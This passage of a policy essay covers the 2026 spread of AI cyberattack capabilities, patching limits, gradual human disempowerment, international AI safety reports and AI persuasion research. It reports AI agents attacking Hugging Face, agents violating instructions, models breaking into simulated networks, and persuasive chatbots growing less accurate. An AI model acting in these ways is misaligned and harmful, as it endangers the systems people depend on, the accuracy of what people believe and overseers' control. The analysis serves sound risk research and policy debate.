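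The buffer therefore ended at different times for different targets. Three and a half months after the Mythos announcement, an open-weight model could occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network, but it was still far behind at the most difficult exploits. If a lag of six to seven months held until December, the best open-weight models that month would have been about as good as the closed models of May or June, which is roughly the level of Mythos Preview. This estimate is an extrapolation from the lag rather than a test result.

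Events that autumn didn't settle the matter. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise with a run of critical flaws known as "Black October". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But these accounts don't establish that the attackers used open-weight models, and reported flaws can also rise because defenders are finding more of them.

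The buffer of four to seven months gave the median company ample time to patch a critical flaw. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon data showing that the median company took 43 days to do so in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Adding two weeks for the software's maintainer to write the patch gives a total of about two months.

That calculation works for a single flaw, but the same few people had thousands to repair. If maintainers repaired 75 serious open-source flaws about every six weeks, 3,900 would take them more than six years. To finish in seven months, they would have had to work about eleven times as fast. They probably sped up after May, but half of all companies also take longer than the median to install a repair.

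Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Axios quotes a researcher at a security company whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. That is only one case, and it comes from a company that sells security, but a 43-day delay would leave a lot of time for such attacks. The buffer was probably long enough to repair the most important software, but much too short to repair everything.

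### Avoid, defend, remedy

Societal adaptation to AI means reducing the harm from a capability without changing how far it has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the options into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. It recommends adaptation alongside limits on access. Those limits become less practical as more developers build advanced AI, and they also block beneficial uses.

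Avoiding an attack means making people less likely to attempt one, for example through prosecution or sanctions. Avoidance was probably the weakest part of the response to Mythos, because police struggle to identify someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and some states shelter hackers.

Most of the effort went into defence, especially finding flaws. But organisations can also protect themselves against flaws that nobody has found yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, protect administrators' accounts, and take old systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. None of this requires access to a frontier model, so a small hospital could have started in April.

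Remedies limit the damage after an attack succeeds. The NCSC advises organisations to keep tested backups and to be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running. These measures deserved more attention in 2026 because many flaws were bound to remain unfixed when the buffer ended.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, working out a response and carrying it out. A society that can complete the cycle faster is more resilient. With Mythos, AISI's tests were quick and the partners were finding flaws within weeks, but putting repairs in place took much longer. Another $100 million of free access to AI would do little to speed up the repairs. Governments could do more by paying open-source maintainers and sending engineers to water companies and hospitals.

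### Restricting access or building resilience

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well. They expect AI's effects to be similarly slow, because organisations have to change how they work. They cite data from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They favour building resilience over restricting access, which they argue would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile once the restrictions failed. They also note that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers.

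The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against restrictions. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas copying an AI model involves no such physical bottleneck.

The main argument for restricting access is that a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the software industry needed time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99 per cent of the serious flaws the model had found were still unrepaired at launch. If Anthropic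 had published the weights that day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws while nearly all were open.

The patching data support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations change slowly. But they weaken the case for relying on resilience alone, because slow adoption holds defenders back more than attackers. A hospital has to check that an update won't break its equipment, while a criminal can try a new tool right away. The figures on working hours don't measure the risk from attackers, since a few skilled ones could do great damage while barely affecting average use. Attackers do face other limits, such as the difficulty of turning stolen access into money. Lambert also regards the strain on emergency cyber teams in October as a sign that the system is working.

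The case also shows the limits of restriction. By July, four publicly available closed models could complete The Last Ones in tests with their safeguards off. Access rules also delayed help for some defenders. Anthropic took eight weeks to expand the programme to more power, water and healthcare organisations, which used up a quarter to a half of a four-to-seven-month buffer. Open-weight models can help defenders too, and Hugging Face used them when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July.

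Safeguards on public models may have slowed the copying of cyberattack skills. An American official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced attack techniques out of the copied answers. This explanation is speculative, especially since Fable had been available for less than four weeks in total when the test results came out.

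On this evidence, a short restriction is worth having if defenders use the time, but an indefinite one would probably fail. Anthropic's staged release was a reasonable way to gain time, and it supported resilience because the partners made repairs while attackers lacked access. The June order was harder to justify because it gave defenders little extra time and briefly took away their newest tools, although they could presumably still use Mythos Preview.

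In a gradual takeoff, defenders will have a series of overlapping buffer periods before dangerous capabilities spread. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December AISI announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and prepare, and that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The models again had their safeguards off and faced no human defenders, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

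OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, they will have similar abilities between January and April 2027, quite possibly before maintainers repair all the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, but the median company took 43 days in 2025.

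## Gradual disempowerment: losing human influence without a single disaster

After the Mythos announcement, defenders knew roughly what to prepare for: attackers using AI to break into computers. But people could also lose control over their societies without any attack, even if every AI system does what its makers intended and every use of it is legal. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It need not involve anything a reporting law would count as an incident.

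### Harm without a culprit

AI policy often divides harms into accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes people's incentives. Their historical example is Europe's railways in 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which by one prominent but disputed account helped to start and widen the First World War.

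A risk is structural if no one person could reduce it much by behaving better. Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 was partly structural. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. More cautious engineers might have prevented the crash, but they would have been under the same pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project.

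Also in 2019, Paul Christiano, who had proposed the four-year test for slow takeoff, described two kinds of AI catastrophe in *What failure looks like*. In one, AI makes society better at achieving goals that can be measured, at the expense of those that can't. In the other, AI systems that tend to expand their own influence come to dominate, and society suddenly breaks down. In the comments, he imagined training AI to do only what people would find acceptable on video. The videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand.

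Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt and very large, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario for 2040 combines fake media that make public debate nearly impossible, attacks on power grids through household devices, pervasive surveillance, and automation that has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs.

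The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks ran down their cash reserves over decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so nothing prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. She adds that a precautionary policy might not help, because each new use of AI brings a clear benefit and very little extra risk. A government that assesses these uses one at a time will approve them all, even if it would have rejected them as a group.

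Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, which people would at least notice. Gradual disempowerment could happen in a peaceful country with a booming economy.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because the systems need them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could end this second kind of influence without seeking power, simply by being a cheaper or better replacement for people.

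In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and wages about 60 per cent. Firms sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does their work, they lose that income. A company that insists on human supervision may lose to faster rivals, and employers pay social security contributions for people but not for AI systems. People who expect AI to take a job also have less reason to train for it, which makes them easier to replace. People might still become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

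Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities failed, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume culture could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, "Sydney", an erratic character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

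Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Their need for skilled workers and willing recruits gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it started.

In principle, these systems can correct each other, since governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments. But harmful influence also spreads between them, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway politicians and the public. AI companies already spend money on elections. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people come to depend on the government, which no longer needs their work or taxes.

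| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests | Rising wealth and life expectancy, though the same systems have also produced slavery and genocide |
| They do so partly because they need people | Strong for the economy, disputed for the state |
| AI will replace people in nearly all important roles | A forecast |
| AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Plausible; recommendation algorithms are an early example |
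| Lost influence in one system weakens correction in the others | Historical examples, but no estimate of how often correction wins |
| The loss becomes permanent | The least tested, since it has no precedent |

Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely gradual disempowerment is. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a personal estimate of 50 per cent for the chance of human extinction through a gradual handover of control. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says its authors are very uncertain.

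### When a state no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes both at 30 per cent. Some years later AI has tripled national income to 300, but total wages have halved to 30 and the owners of capital, now mostly AI companies, receive 270. The tax rate is the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
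| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 (60 per cent) | 9 (10 per cent) |
| Share of revenue that a general strike would stop | Nearly all | 10 per cent |

While factories and offices need workers to run, a general strike cuts off nearly all government revenue for as long as it lasts. Once AI can keep them running, a strike stops only the tax on wages. If five AI companies earned equal shares of all capital income, each would have more financial leverage than all the country's workers together, because its departure would cost the government 18 per cent of its revenue.

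The government also has less financial reason to invest in people. At a 30% tax rate, schooling that costs 3 and raises wages by 20 brings in 6 in tax, twice its cost. If the same schooling later raises wages by only 5, it brings in 1.5, half its cost.

But citizens need not become poorer. Although their after-tax wages fall from 42 to 21, the government could make up the difference with less than a quarter of its revenue. Citizens can also still vote. Pensioners have little power to strike and mostly cost governments more than they pay in tax, yet democracies treat them fairly well because they vote in large numbers. It is uncertain how far this example extends, because governments still need younger workers, who expect to be pensioners one day, and no country has yet tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work matters.

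Kulveit and colleagues support this part of their argument with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported from a study of countries over long periods that reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. But oil only replaces taxes, while advanced AI might also reduce a government's need for soldiers, police and officials, so the history of oil states could understate the danger.

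### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Discussing Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a slow decline would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano partly agreed. He thought the slow phase might last only about a year, and that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

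Kulveit and colleagues think competition would be a problem even for people who had good advice and understood what was happening. A company's AI might accurately warn that automation will weaken workers everywhere, but the company would still lose business if it alone refused to automate. An AI system that serves the company's owners also would not necessarily advise its workers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that individually aligned systems can be harmful in combination. He adds that AI may change people's values, so a system could match its users' values after helping to change them.

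Shulman's objection is still serious, because AI could also help people reach and enforce agreements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose better tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. People would have to set these up while they still had enough influence to make companies and governments take part.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the harm. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before the expected harm arrives. In his metaphor, technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

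This criticism of the scenarios is fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they write far more about why this might fail than about when it has worked. The agent incidents of 2026 prompted companies and legislators to act, but those incidents had identifiable victims and culprits, which a shrinking wage share does not. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he expects major social conflict.

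### Who controls AI that people legally own?

People could lose their influence even while shareholders still own AI companies and citizens still elect governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates formal authority from effective influence, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts has authority but little influence. If she could dismiss the system and run the department without it, her loss of influence would be reversible.

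80,000 Hours gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI and then watches the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. The board can legally overrule it again, but probably won't. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how such deference could reinforce itself. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions and find it harder to challenge the AI later.

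Ownership can also become a weaker source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and politically dominant when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a type of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It suggests that an owner might rationally pay the agents a "salary" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. AI systems could then gain control over resources through a series of deals that benefited the owners.

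Property rights also need enforcing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that rights to trade and own property protect people only while AI systems gain more from trading than from breaking the rules. If people have no leverage left, enforcement must come from another AI or from a constraint built into the AI itself, so people's safety again depends on alignment. The paper gives a computed example in which a small group keeps leverage by controlling something the AI depends on. Chips and electricity would be obvious candidates.

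That example suggests a different outcome, in which a few people control the AI and everyone else loses influence. For someone without shares or political connections, this might feel much like rule by AI. But competition law and taxes could reduce the owners' power, whereas neither would do much to restrain AI systems that even their owners couldn't control.

Some people might also be content to hand over control. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether people chose it knowingly and could reverse their choice.

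### Why past automation may mislead

Workers in most industrial countries became richer and gained the vote during two centuries of automation, but AI may not follow that pattern. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the more complex work around them. A calculator can do a sum, for example, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, as well as the new jobs that automation creates.

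Their reply depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything, but METR's tests still show weaknesses in AI's judgement. Many customers may also want a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is equally competent. If a few essential tasks still need people, wages for those tasks could become very high.

However, high wages would not show that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, but they collapse before automation is complete. In that model, a government that waited for wages to fall before acting would first see them rise for years.

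### Early signs

The best-known employment finding comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In an August 2026 update, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

Other research has found very little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had barely affected pay or hours by 2024. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than during earlier technological shifts. Both studies predate the most capable AI agents.

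These results could all be right. If young people in exposed jobs were 2 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would lower total employment by only about 0.4 per cent, even if none of them found other work. Companies may have stopped hiring beginners while keeping experienced staff, which would barely affect average pay. But higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom also hurt young programmers, and their effects are hard to separate completely from those of AI.

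Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be evidence of displacement in some jobs, not of disempowerment. The argument about the state concerns government revenue, and rich countries still raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions. The wage share of national income is a poor early warning by itself. By some measures, the American share fell by several percentage points after 2000, well before generative AI, although Kulveit and colleagues call the wage share remarkably stable.

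Evidence about culture and personal decisions is thinner still. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations for signs of situational disempowerment, such as a person losing an accurate view of reality or acting against their own values. It suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, people could start to lose influence while they are still employed. This is a prediction to test, and the paper doesn't claim it has already happened across the economy.

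### How far the remedies have got

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals are mostly topics for further research, but some are close enough to existing policy that governments could start on them.

Measurement is the easiest place to start. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular media they create. They don't say what values would be dangerous or define these measures precisely. For example, it isn't obvious who made a decision when an AI system ranked three options and a manager chose the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, and it doesn't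 specify how influence is distributed among people.

Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks use to see whether banks would survive a shock. A tax office or hospital could test its dependence on AI in a similar way by switching off its AI systems for a few days each year and recording which services its staff could still provide. This would show whether people could realistically take back control, which a statistic about AI's share of GDP would not.

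Limits on delegation are the most developed in law. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of most high-risk uses from December 2027. Kulveit and colleagues would go further and restrict AI's autonomy in some fields and its ownership of assets. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade limits that cost them more money, and countries without limits may grow faster. Oversight can also become a formality. Someone who must approve 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so a useful rule would have to specify the reviewer's time, training and power to reject decisions.

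Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to support people and subsidise their participation in important industries, but they give no rates and don't explain how to identify that revenue in a bank that uses AI in every department. A higher tax on all capital income would avoid the need to identify it, but would also fall on companies that use little AI. Either tax would make people's income depend on a government that needs them less.

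*How to Count AIs* observes that the profits from automation will have to go somewhere and that some of the remedies must be political. Citizens who owned a direct share in AI companies could be less dependent on annual government budgets. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but its politicians set the amount and have sometimes cut it. In the worked example, citizens who owned a third of the capital would receive 63 after tax, three times what they lost in wages. No one in this debate has worked out how citizens would acquire such a stake, which could be very expensive once AI companies were worth trillions of dollars.

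Owning shares would replace citizens' lost income but not their power to strike. They would regain some influence if they could vote the shares themselves and couldn't sell them permanently in a bad year. Their best chance of winning those terms would be while companies and governments still needed their work.

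## The International AI Safety Report: building agreement on the evidence

Governments find it hard to act on a slow harm while their advisers disagree about whether it is happening. A gradual takeoff, unlike a sudden one, leaves years to settle such disagreements. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments, forecasters can check their predictions against what happened, and governments can fund reviews of the results. But a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next, and developers keep much of the best evidence to themselves.

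The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough attempt so far to build agreement on the evidence. Governments called for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026.

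### Who writes it

About 30 people write the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its advisory panel. China nominated a member, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not. The panel gives technical feedback, and the writers decide how to use it. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report doesn't need line-by-line approval from governments, which makes it quicker to produce but also easier for them to ignore.

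The contributors have very different views of AI. The writing group included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described accumulative catastrophes; two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*; and Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed a draft. They can catch mistakes that only insiders would notice, but they can also press for gentler wording about their own products. Publishing every comment and reply, as the IPCC does, would let outsiders check for such pressure.

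The published principles of the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) call for it to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow it to note dissenting views if differences remain. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically, and they include four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster gains. This is a fair account of what people know, but it also lets a minister plan for whichever scenario is cheapest to prepare for, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

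A yearly report soon proved too slow. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced the first of two shorter updates. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

These updates matter because the 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition appears in February 2027, readers of the 2026 edition will by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old. AI time horizons that double every four months grow about 11-fold in that time. With an update every four months that took two months to prepare, the newest evidence would never be much more than six months old, and horizons would have grown less than threefold.

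### How the text on cyberattacks changed

The interim report of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The first full edition, in January 2025, said that it could handle tasks of low and medium complexity and that state-sponsored hackers were exploring its use. The February 2026 edition found that criminals and state-associated groups were actively using AI in their operations, and cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. Both full editions left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

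In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against 30 organisations, and Anthropic said that 80 to 90 per cent of the work needed no human intervention, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The 2026 edition came out about five months later. Nine weeks after that, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could take over a small simulated company network by itself. This put the edition out of date on cyberattacks, though it was supposed to serve policymakers for a year.

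Every revision raised the assessment of AI's abilities. Each report may still have been accurate when it was written, because the reports mostly describe existing evidence and AI's abilities did grow. The same pattern in a series of forecasts would suggest bias, since an unbiased forecaster should revise down about as often as up. Current systems are still likely to be stronger than the latest edition describes.

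The same edition can also leave readers with different impressions. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release from the Office of the Chair mentions tasks that take "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because agents sometimes finish longer tasks that they can't finish reliably. A legislator who read only one of them could easily be misled about how far AI had come.

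### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two share a nationality. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN doesn't review their findings. In March 2026 they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The United States objected to the panel, which its representative called "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). Two Americans and two Chinese members still serve on it in a personal capacity.

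The panel published its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Members broadly agree with the text but needn't endorse every point. The report covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including child safety, energy use and languages. For example, machine translation involving Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Problems like this give countries that will never build a frontier model a reason to take part.

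The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military AI. This is a serious gap, since military rivalry could be one of the main reasons countries refuse to slow down.

The UN panel used stronger language about control of AI agents than the International AI Safety Report had in February. The International AI Safety Report says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In July the UN panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. Both statements can be true, because an agent can break a rule without permanently escaping control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten days after the UN report came out.

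Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish shorter briefs before then.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a narrower purpose and covers only technical research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it around a conference in May, with contributors that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They argued that rivals can share some of this research without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. They added societal resilience to their list of priorities because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Writing three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, they also expected abilities like that model's to spread and cause disruption "within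 months".

| | Who takes part | Subject | Particular strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, advised by nominees of 29 countries and three international bodies | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Detailed assessment of the most uncertain risks |
| UN panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | A formal route to every UN member state |
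| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Technical safety research | Agreement between competing American and Chinese developers on what to research |

These three groups share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third, and several other people contribute to more than one. People who think the risks are exaggerated were also less likely to attend the Singapore conference, because it was a meeting about AI safety. Surveys that deliberately include sceptics give a better idea of how much disagreement remains.

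### What experts still disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as artificial general intelligence, an AI had to meet a demanding standard, outperforming 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record, in 2047. In the same spring, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, but they imply very different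 futures.

Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A separate tournament it ran in 2022 supports this. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than a single missed forecast.

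This doesn't mean the people most worried about catastrophe are right. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Participants had months to debate and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but their views hardly converged. The institute later found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and concern about extinction.

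A smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together for eight weeks to find the source of the gap. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. But when the question covered a wider set of very bad outcomes over 1,000 years, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would transform the world and whether people would have time to respond. Participants expected even the most informative events before 2030 to close only a small part of the gap, so better evidence may not produce agreement soon.

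### AI that persuades and AI that informs

During a gradual takeoff, society could get worse at finding out what is true and agreeing on it. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated text could match human writing at changing people's beliefs in experiments. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money.

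The donations matter because people often say in surveys that they have changed their minds but don't behave any differently. However, people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, and a political campaign first has to get strangers to talk to its chatbot. The preprint also doesn't show what happens when several sides use equally persuasive systems.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in 2025, raises more concern about the accuracy of what AI tells people. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that optimised its chatbot to win votes could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

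But the same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans each talk with an AI that used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Attaching AI verdicts to news headlines worked less well. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,159 people. The AI recognised most false headlines, but people got no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They became less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones it was unsure about. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people who trust them more may be less likely to catch those that remain.

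AI has also shown some promise in forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant and found that their forecasts were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model. An assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as one designed to follow good forecasting practice, so some of the benefit may have come from simply talking the question through.

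Tessler and colleagues (2024) used an AI to write statements of common ground for groups of British people debating divisive political questions. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The method might help a citizens' assembly decide what it wants from AI policy, but it is less suited to settling whether a model is dangerous, because a statement that everyone likes could still be wrong.

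The UN panel points out that researchers still don't understand how individual conversations with AI combine to affect a whole society. Governments could meanwhile require AI companies to give independent researchers access to test how accurate and persuasive their chatbots are. The company that trains a chatbot decides whether it should inform people or persuade them, and users can't easily tell which the chatbot is doing.

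### Does agreement lead to action?

Before the February report came out, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the headline quoted him as saying that the ball was in policymakers' hands. Agreement about the evidence spread during 2026, including among people who build AI. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, and Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title in September. That month, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI who warns about its dangers, also published a paper with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

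Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depended on rivals and governments, and President Trump didn't support a slowdown.

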